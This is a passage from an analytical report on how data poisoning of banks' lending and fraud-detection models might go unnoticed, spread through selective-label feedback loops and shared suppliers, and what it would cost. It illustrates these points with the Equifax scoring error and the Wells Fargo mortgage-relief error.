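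A bank has little reason to do all this. When a model's performance declines, a bank ordinarily corrects the labels of newly discovered frauds and refits the model, which would also repair much of the damage from poisoning. A bank could therefore be attacked and recover without ever knowing, like the defenders of Lukas and Kerschbaum's weakly poisoned image models.

Delays make an investigation harder still. Maritz writes in Bizcommunity that criminals sometimes control an account for weeks or months before they move any money. By the time the customer complains, a bank that refits its model every day may have replaced the model dozens of times. The bank can work out which versions learned from the criminals' earlier activity only if it has kept the old models and their training data.

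Even a bank that proved an attack might not disclose it, to protect its reputation or avoid helping imitators. A court case might not reveal it either, since prosecutors can convict a thief of stealing money without proving any effect on a model.

A simple calculation shows how much the silence can tell us. If there have been $N$ separate attacks, and each has a probability $q$ of being discovered, confirmed and made public, the chance that none has become public is

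$$(1-q)^N$$

| Chance that an attack becomes public | After 10 attacks | After 50 attacks | After 300 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 5% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | Almost zero |
| 50% | 0.1% | Almost zero | Almost zero |

The true value of $q$ is unknown, but the difficulties above suggest that it is low. If it were 1%, there would quite likely be no public cases even after 50 attacks. Having none after 300 would be surprising, so the lack of public cases is evidence against widespread poisoning. This evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because a news search can also miss published cases.

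## How decision errors would spread and what they would cost

If a poisoned model gives a loan applicant the wrong score, the harm may outlast the decision, because the decision also determines which repayments the bank sees and trains its next model on. Retraining corrects some of these errors, while others persist or get worse.

| Mistake | What the bank sees later | Effect on the next model |
|---|---|---|
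| Refusing a good borrower | Nothing | The mistake stays |
| Approving a bad borrower | A default, after months or years | Corrects the mistake |
| Missing a fraud that the customer reports | A complaint | Corrects the mistake |
| Missing a fraud that nobody reports | Nothing, so the payment counts as genuine | Reinforces the mistake |
| Blocking a genuine payment | Often a call from the customer | Corrects the mistake if the bank records the answer |

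### Refused borrowers leave no repayment record

Suppose 4% of a group of applicants would default, and a lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 10%. If poisoned data push the estimate for this group up to 20%, the lender refuses all of them. It then gets no new repayment data on the group, so the estimate may stay at 20% however often the lender refits the model.

In the opposite case, the group's true default risk is 20% but the model estimates it at 4%, so the lender approves these applicants. Among the first 50 loans to run their course, it would expect two defaults and get about ten. A lender that tracked this group separately would probably notice the excess.

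The difference is due to selective labels. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) treats them as a missing-data problem and notes that one response is to train on the accepted cases as if they represented everybody. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example of how this can go wrong. The model accepts only people with a particular value of a single feature, and all of them turn out well. When the decision-maker refits the model on these people alone, the training error keeps falling as the model's parameter grows. The data contain no outcomes for refused people that could counter this trend, so the parameter ends up at the largest value allowed.

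Decisions can also change the outcomes that a model predicts. If a lender overestimates a borrower's risk and charges more interest, the loan becomes harder to repay. The borrower may then default because of the extra interest, which makes the wrong estimate look right.

### How much the loop hides

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) simulated this loop with artificial loan applicants. In each of 500 rounds, the lender scored a new batch of applicants, accepted those who looked safe enough, learned whether they repaid and retrained the model on all its loans so far.

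About 1.4% of the loans the model selected were bad when the researchers tested it on previously accepted borrowers, compared with about 21% when they tested it on a representative sample of applicants. A model also trained on the refused applicants' outcomes, which a real lender never sees, did about six percentage points better on average.

The gap may be smaller at an ordinary bank, because the simulated applicants were very risky. In the tests of different acceptance rates, only 30% of them were good borrowers. The errors also didn't keep growing, as the model trained on accepted loans slowly improved with more data, though it never matched the better-informed model. The simulation didn't include an attack, so it shows how much a lender can miss, but not how much the feedback loop would amplify the effects of poisoned data.

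Kozodoi and colleagues also had real data from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain. Of 39,579 loans Monedo approved in the usual way, 39% went bad, meaning the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row. Monedo also approved 1,967 applications at random, and 66% of those loans went bad.

Random approval is the most direct remedy for wrongful refusals, because it gives some of the people the model would refuse a chance to repay. In the example of the group with a true risk of 4%, 50 random approvals would probably be enough to expose the error. About two of those loans would be expected to default, and if the risk really were 20%, the chance of two or fewer defaults would be only about one in 800. But the lender doesn't know which group to test, so it has to approve some applicants of every kind. Monedo's random approvals produced about 530 more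 bad loans than the same number of ordinary approvals would have.

Lenders more often guess whether refused applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. Kozodoi and colleagues compared several ways of guessing and tested the resulting models on applicants Monedo had approved at random. The table shows the share of bad loans among the applicants each model would have accepted.

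| Treatment of refused applicants in training | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 23.9% |
| Count them all as bad | 31.4% |
| Guess from a credit bureau's score | 25.1% |
| Guess using a model trained on accepted loans | 24.6% |
| Label only the clearest cases, using a separate simple model | 22.1% |

Only the last method, designed by Kozodoi and colleagues, clearly improved on leaving out the refused applicants, and the gain was less than two percentage points. They warn that using a model trained on accepted loans to guess whether refused applicants would have repaid can pass on the model's errors. If that model were poisoned, the lender would falsely label wrongly refused applicants as defaults and add them to the training data, where they would otherwise have had no label.

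### Missed fraud and complaints

Fraud detection has a source of correction that lending lacks, since a customer who notices a theft usually has a good reason to report it. Suppose each fraud that enters the training data as "genuine" causes the next model to miss $k$ more frauds, and customers report a share $r$ of missed frauds before the bank trains on them. Each wrong label then leads to

$$k\,(1-r)$$

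new wrong labels. The problem grows from one refit to the next only if this number is above 1. If customers report 90% of missed frauds in time, each wrong label has to cause more than ten further misses. If they report half, it takes more than two. If nobody complains, which is what Paladini and colleagues assumed, anything above one is enough.

No experiment described here has measured $k$. It depends on the model and on whether criminals notice that a type of payment now succeeds and make more payments of that type. But the formula shows why fraudsters who pay from their own or recruits' accounts could do more lasting damage to a model than those who steal from customers.

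### What 250 bad loans would cost

Suppose a lender grants 250 loans of €10,000 to applicants who have a 20% chance of default, because a poisoned model puts their risk at 4%. If the lender loses 60% of the balance on each default, and none of the balance has been paid off by then, the extra expected loss in euros is

$$250 \times 10{,}000 \times (0.20-0.04) \times 0.60 = 240{,}000$$

The 40 extra defaults cost €6,000 each, for a total of €240,000, or €960 for every loan granted. This excludes the €48,000 in interest that the 40 borrowers would have paid if they had repaid one-year loans at 12%.

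The total grows with the number of loans affected each month and the number of months before the lender notices.

| Loans affected each month | Noticed after 1 month | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | €24,000 | €144,000 | €288,000 | €576,000 |
| 250 | €240,000 | €1.44 million | €2.88 million | €5.76 million |
| 2,500 | €2.4 million | €14.4 million | €28.8 million | €57.6 million |

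A lender that relies on defaults alone is unlikely to detect the poisoning within a month, because under Monedo's definition a loan can't count as bad until the borrower has been behind for three months. By then, a lender making 250 of these loans a month would have an extra expected loss of at least €720,000.

The least realistic assumption is the size of the error. In the earlier example of an attacker who repaid 1,000 loans, the default rate in the training data fell by half a percentage point. If the 250 borrowers were only half a percentage point more likely to default than the lender believed, the extra loss would be €7,500.

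Wrongly refusing applicants can cost the lender almost as much as wrongly approving them. If it refuses 250 applicants with a 4% risk of default, it gives up €288,000 in interest from the 240 who would have repaid and avoids €60,000 in losses on the ten who would have defaulted. This leaves it €228,000 worse off, before funding and staff costs. The loss never appears in the lender's accounts. The applicants may also have to borrow elsewhere on worse terms.

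### Wrong scores at Equifax and refused relief at Wells Fargo

Two accidents in the United States give a better idea of what wrong decisions do to people. Neither involved an attacker.

Equifax collects data about most American adults and sells credit scores to lenders. According to the *Consent Order* (2025) from the CFPB, the federal regulator of consumer finance, Equifax introduced "test code" into a live scoring server on 17 March 2022. Some calculations, such as whether someone had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, then used a fixed date instead of the current one. The scoring models were unchanged, but Equifax fed them wrong inputs. It also sold some of these inputs directly, so scores that other companies calculated from them may have been wrong too. Equifax accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

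At Wells Fargo, the fault was in a tool that determined which struggling homeowners could get easier mortgage terms. Fortune (2018) reports that the tool overestimated lawyers' fees for homeowners in foreclosure. HousingWire's *Wells Fargo reveals software error wrongly denied much-needed mortgage modifications* reports that the bank never charged borrowers these fees but used them to decide who qualified. The bank first reported an error that it had corrected in October 2015. WFAE (2018), a North Carolina radio station, reported that a wider internal review then found a related error.

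The Equifax entries below come from the CFPB and the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports*. The Wells Fargo entries come from Fortune and WFAE, which draw on the bank's filings with the US securities regulator.

| | Equifax | Wells Fargo |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | Over 600,000 scored at least 10 points too low | 870 wrongly refused or not offered relief |
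| Size of the error | 139,000 of them scored at least 25 points too low | Enough to make people who qualified appear not to |
| Duration | 17 March to 8 April 2022 | 15 March 2010 to 30 April 2018 |
| Discovery | Within about two weeks | First error corrected after about five and a half years; second found later |
| Harm | Thousands may have been offered worse credit terms | About 545 lost their homes |

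Wells Fargo first put the number of customers refused relief at 625 and set aside $8 million for them, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo sets aside $8M to cover loan-mod mistakes*. That is about $12,800 per customer. IEEE Spectrum's *Wells Fargo Quietly Reveals “Calculation Error” That Affected Customers’ Mortgage Loans* (2018) reports that the bank said there was no clear "cause and effect" between its error and the foreclosures. Some of these homeowners might well have lost their homes even with easier terms.

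Equifax fixed its error quickly but took much longer to tell people. It notified lenders in the summer of 2022, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, and offered to reimburse them if they corrected customers' interest rates. Dozens of lenders and insurers did so. Equifax issued its public statement on 2 August (Singhal, 2022, *Equifax provided inaccurate credit scores for millions of consumers seeking loans*), almost four months after the fix.

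The penalties and compensation came later still:

- Equifax agreed to pay Pennsylvania a $470,000 penalty. About 51,000 residents who applied for loans or insurance may have received lower scores because of the error.
- New York settled for $725,000, with about 76,000 residents affected, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*.
- The CFPB imposed a $15 million penalty, which also covered Equifax's poor handling of complaints about credit files.
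- In the *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), a court document, Equifax agreed to create a $100 million fund while denying liability.

Lawyers for the consumers estimate that the fund covers about 4 million people, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). This is far more than 600,000 because the settlement includes anyone whose reported score or inputs the error changed, even slightly. ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax credit score settlement claims are due Dec. 28* (2026) gives an estimate of $95 to $280 for each valid claim. The court was due to consider final approval on 22 January 2027, nearly five years after the error.

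### What the accidents reveal about an attack

The Wells Fargo error resembles targeted poisoning in that it affected too few customers, about nine a month on average, to change the bank's overall figures much. The refused borrowers couldn't easily have known that an inflated fee was responsible. When some of them lost their homes, this could have looked like evidence that the bank had been right to refuse them.

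A second coding error at Equifax is a better guide than the main one to how long an attack would last. Engineers could end the main error by correcting the code, but the second also left bad records to remove, as poisoning would. In March 2022, it duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 people's credit files. The CFPB found that Equifax fixed the code on 12 April but didn't finish removing the duplicates until at least November. While removing them, Equifax discovered 10,000 more, created since January 2020. A bank with poisoned training data would face the same slow work of finding and removing records, which the attacker would have tried to make look normal.

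Neither accident provides evidence about how likely an attack is. Equifax's own staff changed the live scoring system, which a black-box attacker can't do, so the number of people affected doesn't indicate how many an outsider could affect. The errors also mostly hurt applicants, whereas a thief would want approvals. A thief could choose a few profitable cases and stop before anyone investigated.

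### From one bank to many

Errors can spread most directly through credit bureaus, since a single mistake can reach every lender that buys the affected data. But outsiders normally influence only their own files. They can try to remove a genuine debt by filing a false dispute, but this would usually fail if the lender confirmed the debt. The CFPB found that Equifax, which handles about 765,000 disputes a month, accepted the original lender's answer without review in the vast majority of cases.

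The CFPB also found failures that could help bad data spread. Equifax sometimes deleted disputed debts whether or not the lender had confirmed them. Information it had deleted as wrong could reappear, for instance when a debt collector sold the debt to another company. Every lender that bought the file would then see the error again. But a reappearing error, like a false dispute, would mostly affect decisions about one person.

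Errors could also spread through a software supplier that banks share. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) suggests that organisations often use the same systems because few can afford to build their own. It reports that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same service to screen job applicants. It lists lending among the fields where shared systems are increasingly common, but the 60% figure is for hiring and may not apply to banks.

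The danger from a shared supplier depends on how the model is trained. If each bank trains the supplier's software on its own customers' data, records planted at one bank stay there. An attacker might still use one surrogate to plan attacks on several banks, because their models would be similar, but would have to plant records at each bank.

If the supplier instead trains one model on pooled data, the poison affects every bank but shifts the model less. Suppose ten equally large banks share a model. The attacker's records make up a tenth as much of the training data as they would at a single bank, so they typically move the model about a tenth as far. But the model makes ten times as many decisions, so for small, general shifts the total harm is about the same, and each bank bears a tenth of it. Pooling would be more dangerous if the attacker planted an unusual pattern that few honest records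 contradict, because the pattern might then work at all ten banks.

Shared models can also do harm without an attack. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that when several decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for each one alone. When lenders make different mistakes, an applicant wrongly refused by one may be accepted by another. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants, all three refuse one good applicant in 1,000 if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they share a model.

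But systems that share components don't always make the same mistakes. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, adapted shared image and language models to different tasks and found mixed results. The adaptation method strongly influenced whether the same people got bad outcomes across tasks. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether using a single algorithm raises the risk of systemic exclusion. But it takes seriously the objection that a single algorithm may be easier to game, which is more relevant here.

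### Capital and manual review

Even a serious error at one bank would rarely threaten its survival. In the lending example, the extra loss is 9.6% of the affected loans. Suppose the bank's capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, equals 10% of its total lending. If the poisoned model affected 5% of the loans, the bank would lose about a twentieth of its capital. It would lose nearly all its capital only if it misjudged every borrower by the same 16 percentage points without noticing.

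Manual review is a less dependable limit. A loan officer who checks payslips and bank statements may catch a risky applicant whom the model has passed, but one who relies mainly on the model's credit score would repeat its mistake. Monedo approved loans automatically, so no loan officer would have checked its decisions.

People's decisions also create selective labels. In some of Kozodoi and colleagues' simulations, staff overrode the model using information it didn't have. Training only on accepted loans still made the model worse, whatever share of decisions staff overrode. Manual review can therefore prevent individual losses without giving the bank the repayment records it needs to correct its model.

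### Comparing four kinds of damage

The likelihoods below are judgements about what a black-box outsider could achieve by poisoning, since nobody has counted such attacks.

| Outcome | Likelihood | Likely size |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted theft | Low, but the highest of the four | Tens to hundreds of thousands of euros per campaign, going by the black-box simulations of Paladini and colleagues, which also include gains from evasion |
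| Wrongful refusals | Very low as an aim, somewhat higher as a side effect | Modest for the bank, possibly severe for the people refused, and able to last for years |
| General loss of accuracy | Very low in a large, stable model | Up to millions of euros, depending on the number of decisions and the time to detection |
| System-wide disruption | Remote without access to a shared supplier | Potentially millions of people, though probably with a small effect on most of them |

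Theft is the most likely aim because it pays the attacker, and because an unreported fraud can enter the training data labelled as legitimate, as the attacker wants. Reducing the model's overall accuracy takes far more records and earns a thief nothing directly. The drop in accuracy would also be easier to notice than a few stolen payments, although the bank might attribute it to the model's age.

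Few criminals would pay to have honest people refused credit, and the experiments on poisoning a model to make it less fair required control over labels. But synthetic identity fraud could easily lead to such refusals, because defaults by fake borrowers can make honest people who are new to credit look riskier. The lender would notice the defaults but might never notice that it had started turning away good customers.

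System-wide disruption would require an error to spread through shared data or software and go unnoticed at many institutions at once. In the supervisors' scenarios for such a crisis, hackers break into banks' systems, which would be a much more direct method than planting payments and waiting for banks to retrain their models.
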